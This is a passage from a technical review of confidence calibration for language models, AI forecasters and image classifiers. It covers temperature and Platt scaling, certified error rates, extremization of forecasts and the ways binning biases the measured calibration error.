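Most of the scores for generated code came from token probabilities. If a company withholds these probabilities, a user can ask the model to write a confidence next to its answer, for example "B, 85". The model generates the 85 as ordinary text, so it need not match the probability of the token "B".

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five post-trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three sets of factual questions, and their stated confidence looked better calibrated than their own probabilities. The closed models gave no token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten responses to each question and used the share of the most common answer instead. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for its sampled probabilities. On science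 questions the two were close (0.234 and 0.256) until the researchers asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which lowered the ECE of the stated confidence to 0.065.

Later studies of open models, which do give token probabilities, found these better calibrated than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* compares the two on identical answers from five models on four datasets. The average ECE was 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. Stated confidence ranked the answers with an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities did worse (0.568) when computed after the bare question, but better (0.757) when computed after the prompt that had produced the answer.

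Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated percentages had a higher ECE, up to 0.71, than the probability of "true" in all six of their post-trained models. These high values look worse than they are because the models had to rate all four options of each question. A model that states 90% for every option gets an ECE of 0.65, since three of the four are wrong.

### Recent large models

Large models still tend to overstate their confidence, but the error depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easy science questions.

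In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers computed the true chance from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true chance was 9.6%. Across all margins, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and the other six had an average of 0.150.

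Results for GPT-5.6-sol, a newer model, also conflict. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave it 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and 98.5% on average, but got 82.9% right. The grader sometimes rejected right answers written in an unexpected format, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence on its image task was only 0.1 points above its accuracy.

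In every model family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the smaller model of each generation had the worse (higher) Brier score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports the same pattern on scientific questions, where post-trained models stated a few high values that did not correlate with accuracy.

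### The limit of temperature scaling

Suppose a small model states 0.90 for each of 100 answers, and only 30 are right. The corrected confidence should be 0.30. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of 0.90, which are 2.20, by T:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Corrected confidence | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| ECE | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

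The confidence stays above 0.50 and the ECE above 0.20 no matter how high the temperature is. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that this happens whenever every stated confidence is above one half and accuracy is below one half.

The proof is short. Dividing positive log-odds by a positive T leaves them positive, so every corrected confidence stays above 0.5, and so does their average. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because it adds up the absolute gaps of the bins, while gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall averages. With accuracy below one half, this gives

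ECE ≥ average corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

The limit is the same for any number of bins. Only a correction that can move a confidence across 0.5 avoids it, and Platt scaling can do this because it has an intercept. In the example, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3.04 change 0.90 to 0.30, which reduces the ECE to 0.

A large model can run into the same limit on a hard enough task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state that chance for each. It settled nine of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, with machine-checked proofs. Since no stated chance was below 0.50 and the success rate was 0.103, no temperature could bring the ECE below about 0.40.

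An intercept could correct this overconfidence. For example, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.8 would predict about nine successes in total. The 42 conjectures with a stated chance between 0.50 and 0.59 would get a corrected chance of about 0.06, and the model settled 5% of them. The eight between 0.80 and 0.89 would get about 0.22, and the model settled three of them. The correction would be useful because the stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, so they gave some indication of which conjectures the model could settle.

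### Eleven small models

Shen tested the limit on 11 post-trained open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a laptop. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. From each set, Shen used 200 questions to fit the corrections and the rest (1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA) to measure ECE, with ten equal-width bins.

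The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. Shen first had to shuffle the answer options in TruthfulQA, because option A was correct in all 817 questions of the version used. A model that always answered A would have scored 100% before the shuffle and 24.8% after it.

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy came closer to this nearly constant confidence, not because they expressed more doubt.

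Shen's search for the best temperature stopped at 100. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the search ended there, and accuracy was below one half in all eight:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | 0.5 − accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC | 33.7% | 0.163 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
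| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.495 |
| Llama3.2-1B | ARC | 26.4% | 0.236 | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.531 |
| Llama3.2-1B | TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.252 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.084 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma3-1B | TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 0.263 | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.489 |

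The difference is clearest for Gemma3-1B on ARC, where temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the limit, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. In the published figures, five of the eight cases came within one percentage point of the limit and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, although Shen writes that all eight came within one point. Part of the excess is expected, because even at T = 100 the corrected confidences stay slightly above 0.5, especially those that started near 1.

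Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 cases, by at most 0.019, although Shen writes that Platt scaling beat it throughout. One of the six, Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, is in the table. Accuracy there was only 7 points below one half, so the limit did little harm. Shen chose each temperature to minimise ECE but fitted the Platt curves by minimising log loss, which may have given temperature scaling a small advantage. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, the raw confidences had the lowest ECE, at 0.023 compared with 0.033 after either correction.

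Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 cases and a higher one in seven. Shen still preferred Platt scaling because isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. An invented set of 200 answers shows the effect:

| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
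| Right | 12 (60%) | 20 (50%) | 58 (58%) | 22 (55%) |
| Isotonic | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The algorithm merges the first two levels and the last two, because within each pair accuracy falls as stated confidence rises. Before the merger, a company could accept the top 40, 140 or 180 answers, or all 200. Afterwards, it can accept only the top 140 or all 200. When stated confidence has little to do with accuracy, such reversals are common and most levels disappear. Platt scaling keeps all the levels, but this helps only if their order also holds for new answers.

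### Low ECE with little information

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.477 and 0.531, about what guessing would give. After Platt scaling, Gemma3-1B's confidences on ARC were nearly right on average, but a user could learn little more from them than that each answer had about a one in four chance of being right, which was already clear without the model because most questions had four options.

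An ECE of 0.030 is also less impressive than it looks, because ignoring the stated confidence and giving every new answer the accuracy from the calibration set would lead to about the same ECE. With 200 calibration questions and an accuracy near 25%, that measured accuracy is typically off by about 3 percentage points.

Larger models ranked their answers somewhat better, and Qwen2.5-14B reached an AUROC of 0.655 on ARC and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. But high accuracy did not guarantee good ranking. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding the 10.8% it got wrong.

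Better ranking requires new information, which training can supply. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each training question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much their meanings varied. They used Platt scaling to turn this measure into a probability of error, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to state a number close to that probability. On new trivia and search questions, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Platt scaling supplied the training targets, but the improvement in ranking came from the sampled answers.

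### A guaranteed error rate

A company that lets a small model answer some questions alone needs to know how many of the accepted answers will be wrong. Shen used the 200 calibration questions to put an upper limit on this error rate. At a given threshold, the model has n accepted answers with k errors among them. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so Shen used the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the true error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. If 50 accepted answers contain no errors, the limit R solves

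(1 − R)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives R = 5.8%.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. To allow for this, Shen divided the 5% by the number of distinct confidence levels. With 20 levels, about the average, this gives 0.25%, and the limit for 50 answers without an error rises to 11.3%. Certifying an error rate of 10% would take at least 57 accepted answers without an error. A model that made 16 errors in answering all 200 questions (8%) would have a limit of about 15%, so it could be certified at 20% but not at 10%.

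At a permitted error rate of 20%, three of the 22 combinations received a certificate:

| Model and test | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

At 10%, none did. Qwen2.5-14B's actual error rate on ARC was below 10%, but two hundred questions were too few to prove it. The stated confidence contributed almost nothing to the first certificate, because the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question. The threshold removed many errors only on TruthfulQA, where it sent more than half of the questions to a person.

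Since Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, the raw confidences would have led to the same three certificates. The curve adds a threshold that people can read as a probability. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the certified threshold was 0.702. The curve turned a stated confidence of 100 into 0.94, so the system accepted the answer. On a question about domestic violence law, which the model answered wrongly, the curve turned a stated 90 into 0.696, so the system passed the question to a person.

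The same certificate would not have been valid for isotonic regression. The calculation requires the candidate thresholds to be fixed before anyone looks at the right and wrong answers, and isotonic regression merges levels based on those answers.

### Thresholds on another test

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Shen tested a change of source by choosing thresholds on ARC for an error rate of 20% and using them on TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded 20%, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B accepted 95.9% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. TruthfulQA was much harder for it than ARC, but its stated confidence was about as high.

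A separate temperature for each test helped in one case. Gemma3-12B's excess fell from 12.6 points to 0.9, though its coverage also fell from 99.4% to 34.8%. Llama3.1-8B's excess stayed at almost 30 points, and none of Gemma3-4B's answers were accepted any longer.

Sharing one correction among models did not work either. Shen compared temperatures on the 14 model-test combinations where the search had found one below 100. The average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one per test, and 0.072 with one for each model on each test. Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on ARC, where its best temperature was 0.97, but a strong one on TruthfulQA, where it was 8.94.

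These results come from multiple-choice questions and from models that were no longer new in 2026. Rewording the prompt changed little when Shen tried it with three of the models on TruthfulQA. Median confidence was still between 0.90 and 0.95, while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

### Confidence in ordinary language

People often express confidence without a number, in phrases such as "probably" or "I'm sure". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to this kind of confidence in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Three small language models each rated every answer three times for how confident it would sound to a reader. The researchers summarised the nine ratings by their mean and by how closely they agreed, and fitted the Platt curve to the log-odds of the mean.

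To express the corrected value in words, they built a list of phrases rated by how confident they sound. The system looks up the five phrases with ratings closest to the corrected value, and another language model uses them to rewrite the answer. If an answer sounds 85% certain but similar answers are right only half the time, the rewritten version should sound 50% certain.

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, using 30% of each dataset for fitting. Before any rewriting, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.280 to 0.109, and temperature scaling to 0.127. The ECE here is a version for ratings that vary between readers. The intercept made less difference than it did for Shen's smallest models, probably because the temperature limit rarely mattered much at average accuracies of 72% on MMLU, 56% on SQuAD and 49% on TruthfulQA.

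The wording of the original answers was a weak predictor of which ones were right, with an AUROC of 0.54 on MMLU, 0.50 on SQuAD and 0.62 on TruthfulQA. Rewriting the answers based on the corrected ratings did not improve the AUROC. The researchers got better results when they replaced the ratings with the agreement among 20 sampled answers, corrected that, and used the corrected values to choose the phrases. The AUROC of the rewritten answers was then 0.64, 0.59 and 0.66. However, sampling loses the main advantage of stated confidence, which is that it needs only one response.

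Curves fitted to one dataset improved calibration on the others, but sometimes by much less. The curve fitted to MMLU reduced the ECE of the rewritten TruthfulQA answers by 12%, compared with 40% for a curve fitted to TruthfulQA itself. Answers sounded only about 5 points too confident on MMLU but 36 points too confident on TruthfulQA, so the MMLU correction was too weak. The curve fitted to SQuAD, where answers sounded 29 points too confident, reduced the TruthfulQA ECE by 35%. All these figures depend on language models as stand-ins for human readers, although the researchers checked the ratings against human judgements.

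## Forecasting: a fixed correction that helped one system and hurt another

Shen's small models were overconfident and needed their confidence lowered, but forecasts of future events are often underconfident. If events a forecaster puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, and those at 30% happen 20% of the time, the forecasts are too close to 50% and need a slope above 1. Forecasting researchers call this correction extremization. They often use a fixed slope, which is convenient because the outcomes needed to fit a slope can take months or years to arrive.

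### Why forecasts end up too close to 0.5

One cause is averaging several forecasts. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two analysts each find a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each forecasts 0.70, so their average is also 0.70. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds twice, to 5.4, a probability of 0.84. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives the same answer. But if both analysts had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 0.70 would be right. The best slope therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

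Averaging probabilities also weakens extreme forecasts. The average of 0.99 and 0.80 is 0.895, while averaging their log-odds gives 0.95.

Language models may add some caution of their own. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, reports that language models hedge towards 0.5, probably because of training on human feedback. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 lowered its forecast that a swimming record would stand for another month from 98% to 97%, explicitly as a hedge. In another, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise within a month. Both events happened, but single outcomes are weak evidence of hedging, and 60% was a reasonable forecast because the index had risen in about 61% of past months. Better evidence comes from correcting many forecasts and checking whether the score improves.

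### Extremization is Platt scaling without an intercept

Extremization multiplies the log-odds by a number d above 1:

new p = sigmoid(d × log-odds(p)) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

This is Platt scaling on log-odds with a slope of d and an intercept of 0. It is also temperature scaling with T = 1/d, so it can't move a forecast across 0.5. With d = √3, or about 1.73, the temperature is 0.58 and the map looks like this:

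| Original forecast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After √3 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Log-odds extremization combines n forecasts and corrects them in one step:

log-odds(combined) = d × (1/n) × Σ log-odds(pᵢ)

The average of the log-odds is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds. Alur and colleagues show that the formula is therefore equivalent to applying Platt scaling, with slope d and no intercept, to that geometric mean. For example, forecasts of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds is 3.16, or a probability of 0.76, which a slope of √3 raises to 0.88. Applying the same slope to the ordinary average of the three forecasts, 0.73, gives 0.85.

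### Where √3 comes from

The number goes back to a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. They consider several experts who each estimate some quantity. The person combining the estimates knows the prior, which is the value to expect without any of the experts' information, but doesn't know how that information overlaps. The rule is to take the average and move it away from the prior:

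combined = prior + d × (average − prior)

In their example, GDP growth has averaged 3% in the past, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, an average of 1.33%. For three experts, the theorem leads to a factor of about 1.42. Multiplying the gap between the average prediction and the past average by this factor moves the estimate to 0.64%.

Neyman and Roughgarden choose d to give the best worst-case guarantee. They measure a rule's improvement over the prior as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. They assume diminishing returns, in the rough sense that an expert's information adds less when more is already known. With two experts, plain averaging guarantees 71% of the possible improvement and extremizing guarantees 76%. With seven, the guarantees are 25% and 31%. The chosen d is 1.29 for two experts and about 1.62 for ten, and it approaches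 √3 as the number of experts grows.

√3 is therefore a compromise for someone who doesn't know how much the experts' information overlaps, and any such compromise can be far from the best factor. With ten experts, the best factor is 1 if they all have the same information and 10 if each has an independent part of the total. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no fixed factor can guarantee more than about a third of the possible improvement in both cases.

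The theorem also moves estimates away from the prior, while log-odds extremization with a fixed slope and no intercept moves them away from 0.5, as if every question had a prior of 0.5. These can be opposite directions. If an event has a prior of 0.10 and the average forecast is 0.20, the theorem's rule with d = √3 raises the forecast to 0.27. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers it to 0.08. Adding an intercept of (1 − √3) × log-odds(0.10) = 1.61 moves the log-odds away from the prior instead and gives 0.31.

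Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively recommended applying the factor to log-odds, but warned that the theorem did not clearly apply to them. The factor did well on data from the forecasting site Metaculus. Sevilla was more hesitant about a version that accounts for the historical rate of positive outcomes, and recommended it only where that rate is known and fairly constant.

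### The AIA Forecaster

The Bridgewater system starts with ten independent runs of o3. Each run searches the news and gives a probability. A supervisor, another language model call, then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for information that could settle them. If its confidence in the revised forecast is high, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. The last step is Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3.

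Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and from public data such as share prices. The table gives the Brier scores. For the middle row, they fitted each correction to the same benchmark, leaving out the question being corrected. For the last row, they fitted each correction to an older benchmark.

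| How the correction was set | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Log-odds extremization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at √3 | 0.1076 | – | 0.1085 |
| Fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 | 0.1097 | – |
| Fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 | 0.1134 | – |

Without any correction, the score was 0.1140. Fitting the curve to the same benchmark was only 0.0005 better than using √3. The curve fitted to the older benchmark gave only about half the improvement over the uncorrected score. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling in both settings, as expected with so few questions to fit it on.

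It is not entirely clear which forecasts went into this comparison. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 matches the report's score for the plain average of ten runs, while the corrected score of 0.1076 matches its score for the complete system, which includes the supervisor. With the supervisor but no correction, the score was 0.1125. The correction therefore improved the score by 0.0049 if the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's revisions, and by 0.0064 if it does not.

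The correction matters for the report's main claim that the system matches superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110 on these questions. The system scored slightly worse than that before the correction and slightly better after it, although the final difference is not statistically significant. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were also too cautious, and the best slope for correcting them was 1.72. The system remained ahead when both were corrected. Its own best slope was 2.27, but Alur and colleagues kept √3 to avoid overfitting to one benchmark.

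Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The correction barely changes forecasts near 0.5, and there is little room to improve those near 0 or 1.

### The same slope a year later

In November 2026, researchers from the same laboratory and MIT tried √3 on a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. This time the correction made the Brier score worse:

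| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Forecasts corrected | Combined from ten runs | Single runs |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after √3 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The increase of 0.0025 is small, and Yuan and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. They tested √3 only against their own method, which was significantly better. Still, there is no sign of the improvement seen a year earlier.

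The model and the questions both changed, so we can't tell from the comparison which caused the reversal. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. The warning in its prompt that the scoring would penalise overconfidence is an unlikely explanation, because it should make forecasts more cautious and the √3 correction more useful.

The use of single runs may also have contributed. One passage in the paper describes the corrected forecasts as an average over several runs, but the starting score of 0.1517 is for single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417 without correction. Averaging removes random errors that make some single forecasts too extreme, so the average can need a steeper slope than single runs do. For example, suppose that events have a true chance of 0.70, and that a single run gives them 0.50 half the time and 0.84 the other half. The forecasts of 0.84 are already too high, and a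 slope of √3 raises them to 0.95. The average of many runs is 0.67, which is slightly too low and needs a slope of about 1.2.

### Questions and their negations

Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in whether forecasts for related questions were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. They had the forecaster answer both versions separately and measured the squared difference between the sum and 1. With √3, the average squared difference rose by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076.

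Extremization can enlarge an existing error of this kind, but it does not create one. If the two forecasts are 0.70 and 0.30, they become 0.81 and 0.19, which still add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.40, which add up to 1.10, become 0.81 and 0.33, which add up to 1.14. The squared error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

Adding an intercept would make the probabilities of an event and its negation inconsistent, even if they originally summed to 1. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.5, 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.79 and 0.41. An intercept therefore suits questions that share a consistent form, such as "Will this happen by June?", where forecasts may systematically overestimate or underestimate the probability of "yes". Anyone who also forecasts the negation should subtract the corrected probability from 1.

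For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, extremizing the forecasts with √3 reduced the error by 5%. The probabilities in these sets probably tended to add up to more than 1, since lowering all forecasts by the same percentage also reduced the error. Extremization lowers any probability that is already below 0.5, so it can reduce such a total.

Yuan and colleagues train a small language model to revise related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and the negation error by 89%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on information that a correction of the numbers alone cannot use.

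### What a wrong slope costs

Suppose that events with a forecast of 0.70 really do happen 70% of the time. The expected Brier score is then 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210. A slope of √3 changes the forecast to 0.81 and adds the square of the error:

0.210 + (0.813 − 0.700)² = 0.223

If the events happen 81% of the time, leaving the forecast at 0.70 worsens the Brier score by the same amount. The two forecasts score equally well if the events happen about 76% of the time, halfway between them, which corresponds to a right slope of 1.33. The result is similar for other forecasts between 0.60 and 0.90, so a slope of √3 improves the Brier score only if the right slope is above roughly 1.3.

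The Brier score understates the danger of the correction for forecasts near 0 or 1. The correction moves a forecast of 0.97 to about 0.998, or from odds of 32 to 1 to about 400 to 1. If 0.97 was right, the expected Brier score rises by less than 0.001, but someone who bets at the new odds will lose far more often than those odds imply.

### An offset for each source of questions

ForecastBench draws on nine sources, and their base rates differ widely. In the figures that Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives for past questions, "yes" was right for 42% of those about US economic data and 58% of those about share prices, but for 99% of those about whether a swimming record would stand. Murphy's forecasting system, first published in April 2026, can correct for such differences with hierarchical Platt scaling:

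new p = sigmoid(a × log-odds(p) + b + δₛ)

All sources share the slope a and the intercept b, and each source s has its own offset δₛ. The clustered curves for code also had separate slopes, so they needed more labels per group.

A source with few resolved questions could get an extreme offset by chance. To prevent this, Murphy adds a penalty of λ × Σ δₛ² to the log loss, with λ = 1. Suppose the shared curve gives 0.50 to every question from one source, but 60% of the events happen. Without the penalty, the offset would be 0.41 and the new forecast 0.60. With the penalty, and with the log loss summed over all questions, the new forecast would be 0.57 for a source with 20 questions and almost 0.60 for one with 200. Murphy did not tune λ but reports that values within a factor of ten made little difference.

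An offset raises or lowers all forecasts from a source. According to Murphy, the system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of statistical data. If forecasts from one source are too high above 0.5 and too low below it, correcting them requires a smaller slope, and an offset doesn't change the slope.

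The results depended on the model. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, both versions of Platt scaling helped a little. The table shows the gains in the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Around an index of 70, a one-point gain corresponds to a drop of about 0.006 in the Brier score.

| | With market forecasts in the prompt | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Platt scaling | +0.72 | +1.48 |
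| Hierarchical Platt scaling | +0.98 | +1.80 |

The gains were smaller when the model could see the market or crowd forecast, which left less to correct. Most of the gain came from the shared slope and intercept, and the offsets added only about 0.3 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the study's main model, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration.

Even these results may be too favourable. Murphy tested each forecast with a curve fitted to all the other forecasts, but some of those concerned the same question. A question about a share price, for example, can have separate outcomes after 7, 30 and 90 days. If the price jumps in the first week and stays high, all three outcomes are "yes", so a curve fitted to two of them already includes information about the third. The test set had 791 outcomes but only 355 questions. A stricter test would fit the curve without any outcomes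 from the question being tested. Since the easier test showed no clear gain for Gemini, a stricter one would be unlikely to show one.

Murphy also tried multiplying the average log-odds by a factor that shrinks when the runs disagree and cannot exceed 1. Cross-validation gave a factor of 1 throughout. This suggests that the averaged forecasts were not too extreme, but the test could not show whether a factor above 1 would have helped.

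### When to fix, fit and refit

A team with no resolved questions for its own system has to choose a slope without data. A slope of 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged, is the safer choice unless there is evidence of strong hedging. A slope of √3 helped o3 but hurt GPT-5.1, so its success with one model is weak evidence about another.

With enough resolved questions, the team can fit the slope. If all forecasts are 0.20 or 0.80 and already well calibrated, 50 questions determine the slope to within about ±0.5, and 500 to within about ±0.16 (95% ranges). Fifty questions may be too few to tell whether √3 would help or hurt. The ranges are wider if many outcomes depend on the same event, such as an election. Yuan and colleagues tested only the fixed slope for GPT-5.1, although they could have fitted one to almost a year of resolved questions.

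The questions used for fitting should resemble those the system will answer. For the AIA Forecaster, a curve fitted to another benchmark did worse than the fixed √3. An intercept or offset is especially sensitive to the mix of questions, because it depends on how often the answer is "yes". As with question answering, a new model or prompt calls for a new fit. So does a different number of runs or an extra step such as the supervisor, since these can also change how cautious the forecasts are.

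Waiting for new outcomes after every change would be slow, so developers can instead test the new system on questions that have already been resolved, with a search tool that returns only older pages. The questions must come from after the model's training data ends. Date filters are also unreliable. When Alur and colleagues set a July 2024 cutoff for one search, it returned a share price from July 2025 because the page displayed live data.

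Such leaks make forecasts right more often than they will be in real use, so the fitted slope can be too steep. In the tests with o3, removing every suspicious forecast changed the Brier score by only 0.2%. With the open model OSS-120b, leaks affected 57% of the questions on another benchmark, and its Brier score looked better than that of any other model tested.

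## Image classifiers: measured error that grows with the number of bins

Many of the studies described so far judged a correction partly by its ECE, which depends on the bins the evaluator chooses. Research on image classifiers shows how much this choice can matter. An image classifier gives every class a probability, answers with the most probable class and uses that class's probability as its confidence. Each answer is right or wrong, so Platt scaling works here as it does for a language model's answers.

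Platt's curve is continuous, so two images almost never get the same probability. The evaluator must therefore group predictions with similar confidence and assume that accuracy hardly changes within a group. If it does change, the measured error can be too low.

### Why a bin can hide error

Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.8 and gets 60% of them right.

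| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Two bins | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 |

Every confidence is wrong by 20 points, but in a single bin the two errors have opposite signs and cancel.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, grouping predictions into bins can hide calibration error but never add any. Let g be accuracy minus confidence at one exact confidence. The true error in a bin is the average of |g|, while the binned error is |average of g|. The binned error cannot be larger, because positive and negative gaps offset each other when they are averaged before taking the absolute value. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex (bowl-shaped or V-shaped) function, including the square. With a single bin, it shows that the true error is at least the gap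 between average confidence and overall accuracy, which is the fact behind the limit on temperature scaling. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) proves an equivalent result.

Splitting existing bins never lowers the binned error, but drawing a larger number of new bins can. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an example in which accuracy alternates between a fixed amount above the confidence and the same amount below it. Suppose the confidences are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and accuracy goes through 25 of these cycles, always 20 percentage points above or below the confidence. The true ECE is 0.20. Ten equal-width bins over this range give 0.04, 25 bins give 0 because each contains exactly one cycle, and 50 bins give the correct 0.20.

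For any bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All confidences lie between 0.49 and 0.51. In a bin with a mean confidence of 0.50, every answer in the lower half is right and every answer in the upper half is wrong. The bin's accuracy is 50%, which matches its mean confidence, so its measured error is 0. But at any exact confidence the accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so each confidence is wrong by at least 49 points.

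Real classifiers probably don't behave like this. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, argue that the accuracy of a classifier trained in the usual way should not fall as its confidence rises. If that is true, B equal-count bins can hide an ECE of at most 1/B, or 0.067 with 15 bins, because confidence and accuracy can each rise by at most 1 across all the bins, so neither can change much in every bin.

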